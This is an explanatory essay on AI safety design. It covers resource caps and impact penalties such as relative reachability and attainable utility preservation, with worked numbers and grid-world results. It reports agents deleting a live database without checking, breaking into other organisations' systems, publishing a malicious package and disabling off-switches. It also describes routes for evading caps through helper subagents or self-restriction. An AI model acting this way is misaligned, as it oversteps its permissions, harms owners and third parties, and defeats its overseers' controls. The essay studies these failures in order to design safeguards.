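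The meter is accurate throughout, so no resources are hidden from the count. The problem more closely resembles what Arbital calls the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. When a restriction rules out an agent's best plan, the new best plan may be a similar one that the restriction doesn't cover. Arbital applies this to imperfect impact measures, which give an agent more reason to look for gaps the more they restrict it.

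A penalty on resource use can lead an agent to choose a high-impact plan even when resource use and impact are strongly correlated. For example, a job might have 100 equally beneficial plans, using 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 units of a resource. Each plan's side effects equal the number of units it uses, except that the one-unit plan is a powerful shortcut with side effects of 90. The correlation across all 100 plans is still 0.95, but the penalty favors the shortcut because it uses the fewest units. A designer who examined ten plans at random would have a 90% chance of missing the shortcut and finding a perfect correlation.

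An agent that chose among these plans at random would cause side effects of about 51 on average. A resource penalty, however small, makes an agent always choose the shortcut, which causes side effects of 90 and is the plan for which resource use is the most misleading proxy for impact.

A hard cap does this only when it is tight. Under a cap of 10 units, the agent can choose among ten plans and has no reason to prefer the one that uses the fewest resources. If it picks one at random, its side effects average 14.4. Under a cap of 1 unit, only the shortcut is left. A loose cap therefore has an advantage over a penalty here, but not if the shortcut also produces slightly more benefit than the other plans, because the agent then prefers the shortcut under any cap.

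### Saving on checks

A penalty on resource use can also discourage checking, because checks use resources. Suppose an agent is about to run a command that has a 5% chance of deleting the wrong data, and a check that uses 1 unit would prevent the mistake. If the agent would lose its benefit of 30 from the deletion, the check is worth 1.5 to the agent, so with a penalty of 4 per unit it runs the command without checking. If the owner would lose 1,000, the check is worth 50 to the owner.

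When PocketOS's founder asked the agent to explain itself, it said it had guessed without checking what the volume contained or reading Railway's documentation. A model's explanation after the fact may not give the real cause, and Jacobs reports nothing to suggest that the agent was trying to save tokens. But a token penalty would encourage this kind of carelessness, since reading documentation can use many more tokens than sending one command.

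More thinking doesn't guarantee a better decision, either. In another of the incidents Anthropic describes, an internal research model used roughly 50,000 tokens considering whether the internet it had reached was real. It wrongly concluded that the internet was simulated, then broke into other organisations' systems. It stopped much later, after recognising the name of a real company.

Reducing waste can also increase an agent's effect per token. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies small language-model agents that repeat a call they have just seen fail. Preventing the repetition saves tokens, but the paper warns that an agent that keeps trying new calls after several failures may do more damage than one stuck repeating the same call.

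The opposite approach is to charge an agent for its effects and not for its thinking. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes prices for actions such as payments, emails, database writes and code deployment, but none for internal reasoning or generating tokens. Reading the documentation would add nothing to the charge, while deleting the database could add a lot. The designer has to specify in advance which outside systems the charges cover.

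### Why an AI's own electricity use can't measure its impact

Armstrong and Levinstein consider electricity in one of their proposed definitions of low impact. They would describe the world by millions or even billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI has a low impact if the probabilities of the results are nearly the same whether or not anyone turned it on.

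They point out that the AI's own electricity use can't be one of these measurements, because whether any is used depends entirely on whether the AI is turned on. If this were the only measurement, turning the AI on would raise the probability of electricity use from 0 to 1, the largest possible change, whether the AI painted one car or took over the planet. Every action would get the same penalty, so the penalty would have no influence on what the AI did.

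The whole county's electricity use could be a measurement, as long as the AI's ordinary share is likely to be too small to distinguish from normal variation. Suppose the county's use varies by 50 megawatts from day to day. An AI that draws 1 megawatt would hardly affect the probabilities, but one that took over other computers and drew 500 megawatts would change them greatly. Resource use is then evidence of impact once it is large enough to be detected outside the AI.

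The remark isn't an objection to penalising an agent's electricity use for other reasons. A per-unit penalty is still larger for 6 units than for 4. But low consumption doesn't mean the rest of the world is unchanged. Armstrong and Levinstein want many measurements because it should be hard for an AI to gain great power without changing some of them. A resource budget usually includes only a few measurements, and an agent can delete a database while barely changing any of them.

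### Penalised computation and generality

Limits on computation might also reduce impact by making an agent less general, and so less able to devise unusual plans. A contributor to an online forum suggested this in response to a proposal to penalize a system for every bit it flips, with a penalty per bit that starts very low and rises steeply.

The contributor compared two ways of answering questions. If the questions come from a known range, the fastest way is to store the answers in a table and find each one through a short series of yes-or-no tests, but the table is of little use for questions outside that range. The most general way is to simulate the process that produces the questions. For our world, that would mean simulating possible histories of the universe, which would take an enormous amount of computation. If the two methods are opposite ends of a single trade-off between speed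 and generality, penalising computation pushes a system towards the table. The contributor called this a suspicion and said only that the trade-off "probably" exists.

Multiplication shows how the best method can depend on which resources the designer penalises. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by the school method takes about 100 single-digit multiplications and some additions, and the method works for numbers of any length. Looking up the answer in a table of all such products would take only about 66 yes-or-no tests, but the table would have nearly 10²⁰ entries. The table is better if only computation is penalised, but the school method is far better once memory is penalised too. A broad resource penalty could therefore favour general methods.

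Even if the suspicion is right, a less general agent isn't always safer. It may be less likely to invent a way to take over the Earth's resources, but it may also be more likely to mishandle an unfamiliar system, and it needs very little generality to send a damaging deletion command.

### The risks a resource limit covers

Resource limits are most useful against harm that grows the longer an agent runs. The two research agents in the eleven-day loop spent an average of about $3 a minute, so at that rate a $500 cap would have stopped them in about three hours. A cap can also stop unlimited expansion, because an agent covering the planet with paperclip factories needs more materials, energy and machines at every stage.

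In the package incident, a time limit ended the session while the model was preparing a second malicious package, but the first had already run on 15 systems. If the model had otherwise behaved the same way, a cap of 1,000 actions would have ended the run before the first package was published. However, an agent that already had an account with the registry could have published the package under a much lower cap.

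When an agent can do the damage with the first unit of a resource it uses, the designer has to restrict what the agent may do with that resource. Railway could require confirmation before a deletion, for example, and the owner could give the agent an account that can't reach live data. *Feedback That Backfires* also treats a step limit and confirmation before side effects as separate safeguards, and recommends keeping both.

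## Combining resource limits with impact penalties

An agent limited to ten commands can still delete a database with the first one. To address this, a designer can combine the resource limit with an **impact penalty**, a term in the agent's objective that lowers its score for changing the world, measured against a baseline such as doing nothing. The limit and the penalty can work against each other, but each can also make up for some of the other's weaknesses.

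### Three ways to measure impact

If *v* stands for a possible set of results from Armstrong and Levinstein's many measurements of the world, one version of their penalty is

*R* = the largest value, over all *v*, of |P(*v* if on) − P(*v* if off)|.

If one set of results has a probability of 0.10 with the AI off and 0.35 with it on, and no other set's probability changes by more, *R* is 0.25. The comparison needs some chance that the AI stays off, so one proposal is to send the start signal through an unstable gas that might, very rarely, block it.

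Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, look at which states of the world the agent can still bring about. Their penalty is the average loss of reachability over all *N* states:

*d* = (1/*N*) × the sum of max(reachability from the baseline − reachability now, 0).

In the simplest version, without chance events, a state's reachability is 1 if the agent can ever get to it and 0 if it can't. If there are 100 states and the agent can no longer reach 20 that it could have reached from the baseline, *d* is 0.2. Newly reachable states don't affect the penalty.

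Attainable utility preservation uses a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Turner gives the deduction for taking action *a* in state *s* as

*λ* × Σ|*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)| / Σ*Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅),

where ∅ means doing nothing and *Qᵢ* is the most the agent could still achieve on auxiliary goal *i* after that choice. Suppose there are two such goals, and the agent could achieve 10 on each after doing nothing. If an action changes these to 7 and 12, the changes add up to 5, and the deduction is 5/20 of *λ*. Gains count as well as losses because an agent that prevents its own shutdown becomes more able to pursue almost any goal.

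Krakovna and colleagues considered a strict limit on impact and rejected it for general use. An agent that must never make its starting state unreachable can't make an omelette, however much its owner wants one, because it can't unbreak the eggs. A penalty can be large enough to stop the agent from breaking a vase to save a few steps, yet small enough to let it break eggs for breakfast. A designer may want a resource limit that no benefit can outweigh, but some irreversible impact is often the point of the task.

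### When the cheaper plan has more impact

Suppose two plans achieve the same result, worth 20. Plan X uses 2 units of a resource and has an impact of 3. Plan Y uses 5 units and has an impact of 1. With a penalty of *p* per unit of the resource and an impact weight of *μ*, the agent scores 20 − 2*p* − 3*μ* for X and 20 − 5*p* − *μ* for Y. It prefers Y only if 2*μ* exceeds 3*p*. The table uses *μ* = 2.

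| Resource limit | Score for X | Score for Y | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 18 | Y |
| Price of 1 per unit | 12 | 13 | Y |
| Price of 2 per unit | 10 | 8 | X |
| Hard cap of 4 units | 14 | Not available | X |

Raising the resource weight from 1 to 2 triples the agent's impact, even though the impact weight *μ* hasn't changed. The designer can make the agent choose Y again by raising *μ* above 3, but only while Y still scores more than doing nothing. Once the resource weight is above about 3.1, no value of *μ* makes the agent choose Y.

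Under the cap of 4, no weight *μ* makes the agent choose Y, whatever the penalty on resource use. The agent runs X if *μ* is below about 6.7 and does nothing if it is higher. Increasing the benefit doesn't help, because it increases equally for both plans and only makes the agent less willing to do nothing. With a cap of 5 and no penalty on resource use, the agent chooses Y for any positive *μ* below 20.

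An experiment by Krakovna and colleagues contains a small version of this conflict. In a grid world called Box, the agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal and a penalty of 1 for each step it uses. The shortest path pushes a box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, while a slightly longer path leaves the box movable. Without an impact penalty, the agent took the short path. Penalties based on relative reachability or attainable utility made it take the longer one. A cruder penalty, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state, failed because both paths made that impossible and so incurred the full penalty.

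The researchers tried eight penalty weights, from 0.1 to 300, and kept whichever scored best on a safety measure hidden from the agent. The experiment shows that a suitable weight exists, but a designer without such a measure might not find it.

Turner tested attainable utility preservation in a much larger setting, SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earned reward for jobs such as building grey patterns in marked places. Its reward did not protect the fragile green patterns nearby, and the side-effect score measured how much their final arrangement differed from what it would have been without the agent. The penalty used a single auxiliary goal, produced by a neural network trained to compress views of the game into one number.

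| Task | Side effects, as a share of the ordinary agent's |
|---|---|
| Building, with few green patterns | 28% |
| Removing red cells | About 75% |
| Building, with more green patterns | 63% |
| Building, with new cells appearing at random | 39% |

The effect on resource use varied between tasks. With more green patterns, the careful agent's episodes averaged about 780 steps, against 472 for the ordinary agent, and it earned less reward. With new cells appearing at random, the careful agent's episodes were a third shorter than the ordinary agent's, and it earned 11% more reward. So low-impact behaviour doesn't always take longer, but a cap of 500 steps would probably have interrupted the careful agent more often on the first of these tasks. Turner tested the agents on the levels they had trained on. None of these experiments used a language model or varied a resource limit.

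### Does an impact penalty discourage seeking slack?

Attainable utility preservation should counter an agent's motive to escape a cap, since extra tokens or money help with most goals. How well it does so has to be inferred from the formula.

For SafeLife, Turner averaged the changes over the auxiliary goals and left out the scaling, which makes the arithmetic easier. Suppose each unit in the agent's budget adds 1 to what it could achieve on each auxiliary goal. The agent in the running example has a cap of 4 units, and another team offers it spare units that expire today. Taking one unit raises the average by 1, so the penalty is *λ*.

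By the same formula, the agent also incurs a penalty of *λ* for each unit of its own budget that it spends, because doing nothing would have saved that unit for other goals. The impact penalty is therefore also a resource penalty. Acquiring an extra unit and then using it incurs a penalty of 2*λ*. With a stakes factor of *k*, the benefit at the cap rises at a rate of 4*k* per unit, so the agent uses its full 4 units if *λ* is at most 4*k* and has no reason to accept more if *λ* is at least 2*k*. At *k* = 1, any *λ* from 2 to 4 meets both conditions. At *k* = 10, the same values, like the other fixed penalties, are too small to remove the agent's reason to accept more.

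Some budgets, such as time, run down even when the agent is idle, so the agent incurs no extra penalty for spending them on work. Turner's grid-world episodes ended after at most 20 steps, and waiting counted as a step, so they didn't test whether the penalty discourages an agent from spending a budget it could have saved.

The penalty has a bigger gap if the agent can break the cap at any time. An agent that does nothing now can still break the cap one step later, so breaking it now barely changes the most the agent could achieve, and the penalty is close to zero. The penalty was larger for the spare units because that offer was about to expire.

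Turner found this weakness in a grid world where the episode ends early unless the agent disables an off-switch within two steps. A version of the method that looked only one step ahead disabled the switch, because it could still have done so after waiting one step. The full version compared the results of waiting until the ninth step, when it would have been too late to disable the switch, and left the switch alone. Looking further ahead may not protect a token budget, because an idle agent uses no tokens and so may never lose the opportunity to break the cap.

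Relative reachability is worse suited to protecting a cap because it counts only losses, so it discourages the agent from using up its budget but not from obtaining a larger one. Krakovna and colleagues ran a version of the off-switch test with a baseline in which the agent had never acted. Agents disabled the switch when their relative reachability or attainable utility penalty counted only losses, but not when it counted gains as well.

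### Giving the extra power to a helper

A penalty on the agent's own abilities has another weakness, which Armstrong (2020) describes in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. The agent can build a helper and instruct it to keep the agent's ability to achieve an auxiliary goal unchanged if the agent starts to pursue that goal. Otherwise, the helper can do anything.

The penalty depends on how well the agent would do if it pursued the auxiliary goal. The first instruction keeps that number constant, so building the helper incurs little or no penalty. Afterwards the agent does nothing while the helper works without restriction. Doing nothing always incurs no penalty when the baseline is doing nothing at each step.

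With a baseline in which the agent never acted at all, the helper has to obey looser limits than the agent, which restrict what it does but not what it is able to do. In Armstrong's example, the auxiliary goal is to press a red button. The agent must keep its distance from the button, because standing nearby would make it more able to press it. A helper outside the agent's control can walk right past the button, provided it doesn't press it.

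The same method could get around a budget. Suppose an agent with 4 units can start a helper on another account that has 6. If the helper takes orders, the agent could direct all 10 units towards any auxiliary goal, and the penalty rises accordingly. If the agent gives up control of the helper, its own ability is still that of an agent with 4 units. Armstrong concludes that helpers let an agent become stronger than such a penalty would allow, but not weaker. This is a problem for a resource cap, because an agent that seeks slack is trying to become stronger.

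Armstrong argues more generally that the agent can evade the penalty by restricting its own future choices, so it may not even need a helper. For example, a computing credit that can be used only for the current job doesn't help with the auxiliary goals, unless the job itself is one of them. The agent could therefore accept any amount of such credit without a penalty.

These are constructed examples, and Armstrong doesn't report an agent discovering the trick. Adding auxiliary goals could make the plan harder because the helper has to satisfy each one, though he expects a capable agent to also have more ways of satisfying them. One reader of his post suspected that a robust measure would have to include details of the particular environment, such as who is responsible for what. Another disagreed, citing evidence that simple measures already work in complex settings.

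Naiff and Goel note that using helpers does not change an agent's score on a measure based on the state of the world, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's, because the measure counts a change no matter who causes it. They add that an agent could also evade an ability-based penalty by persuading a person to do the work.

A hard cap can close part of the gap. Ye and Tan's rule takes helpers' budgets out of the agent's own, so the agent and its helper would share the original 4 units no matter who controls the helper. Neither this rule nor a penalty on the agent's own abilities covers a helper that runs on a stranger's account.

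### Limiting the damage from a flawed measure

A badly chosen baseline can make an agent cause harm in order to lower its measured impact. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated two such failures, both in small agents that learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes.

In the first, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. If the baseline is the starting state, the customer's meal counts as an irreversible change. With the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties, the agent took the dish off the belt to preserve the status quo.

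In the second, the agent earns 50 for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the vase breaks in that world, so an intact vase keeps adding to the penalty. With most versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment prevented both failures.

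A resource limit would have affected the two cases differently. The agent could reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it took the sushi, so neither a penalty nor a cap on steps would have discouraged it from taking the sushi. Putting the vase back took extra steps, so a large enough penalty on each step might have discouraged the agent from doing that.

Arbital describes much larger versions. An AI told to cure cancer with minimum impact might kill people to keep the death rate where it was. It might spread across galaxies to keep everything as it would have been, or build a system to control the weather so that its later actions don't disturb the weather. It might alter its programmers so that they behave as if it had done nothing. A cap on energy and materials would rule out spreading across galaxies, and probably controlling the weather. It might not stop the AI from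 manipulating a few programmers, which could take little more than conversation.

Suppose a job takes 4 units of resources and leaves a measured impact of 10. Each further unit spent on reversing the job's effects lowers the measured impact by 1, whether or not anyone wants them reversed. With an impact weight of 2 and no resource limit, the agent spends 10 more units on reversing them. A cap of 6 units leaves only 2 for this. A resource penalty above 2 per unit stops the reversal altogether, but with that penalty and impact weight, the agent choosing between X and Y would pick X.

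The cap works here because it doesn't depend on a baseline. Arbital describes another case where this matters, crediting Armstrong. Two AIs have the same task, and each would take over if the other stopped. Each has a low measured impact because the other would have done the same work, even though together they change a great deal. A shared cap counts the resources both use, regardless of what either would have done alone.

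### When the cap interrupts a repair

Some offsetting is useful. In an example that Naiff and Goel discuss, a robot opens a door to fetch groceries and should close it before leaving. They suggest that a baseline covering a short period might encourage this clean-up without encouraging the agent to reverse old changes that people now rely on. But if a cutoff ends the run during that period, the door stays open unless the agent has resources reserved for clean-up.

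Some impact penalties can help an agent prepare for a cutoff, because they already estimate what would happen if the agent stopped. To catch delayed effects, Krakovna and colleagues compare what happens if the agent acts once and then does nothing with what happens if it does nothing from the start. They define doing nothing as having the same effect as being switched off, and a hard cap also switches the agent off when it is reached. The comparison should therefore discourage an action that would be harmful if the cutoff came right after it.

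But it assumes that the agent always stops there, even when the budget is ample. The earlier migration is worth 36 when complete. If the half-finished state counts as a change of 20, starting the migration incurs a penalty of 20. If the measure counts changes in both directions, finishing it incurs another 20, because that changes the broken state back into a working one. The total of 40 is more than the migration is worth, so the agent never begins. If only losses count, the total is 20, and the agent goes ahead.

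Once the system is half migrated, the baseline for the next step includes the damage. Leaving it broken then incurs no penalty, but repairing it does if the measure penalizes change in either direction. In a related example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent is driving along a winding road. Doing nothing would mean a crash, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but say it is hard to define one that suits every task. For an agent with a budget, the default could be an orderly shutdown, if the designer has kept enough in reserve to complete it.
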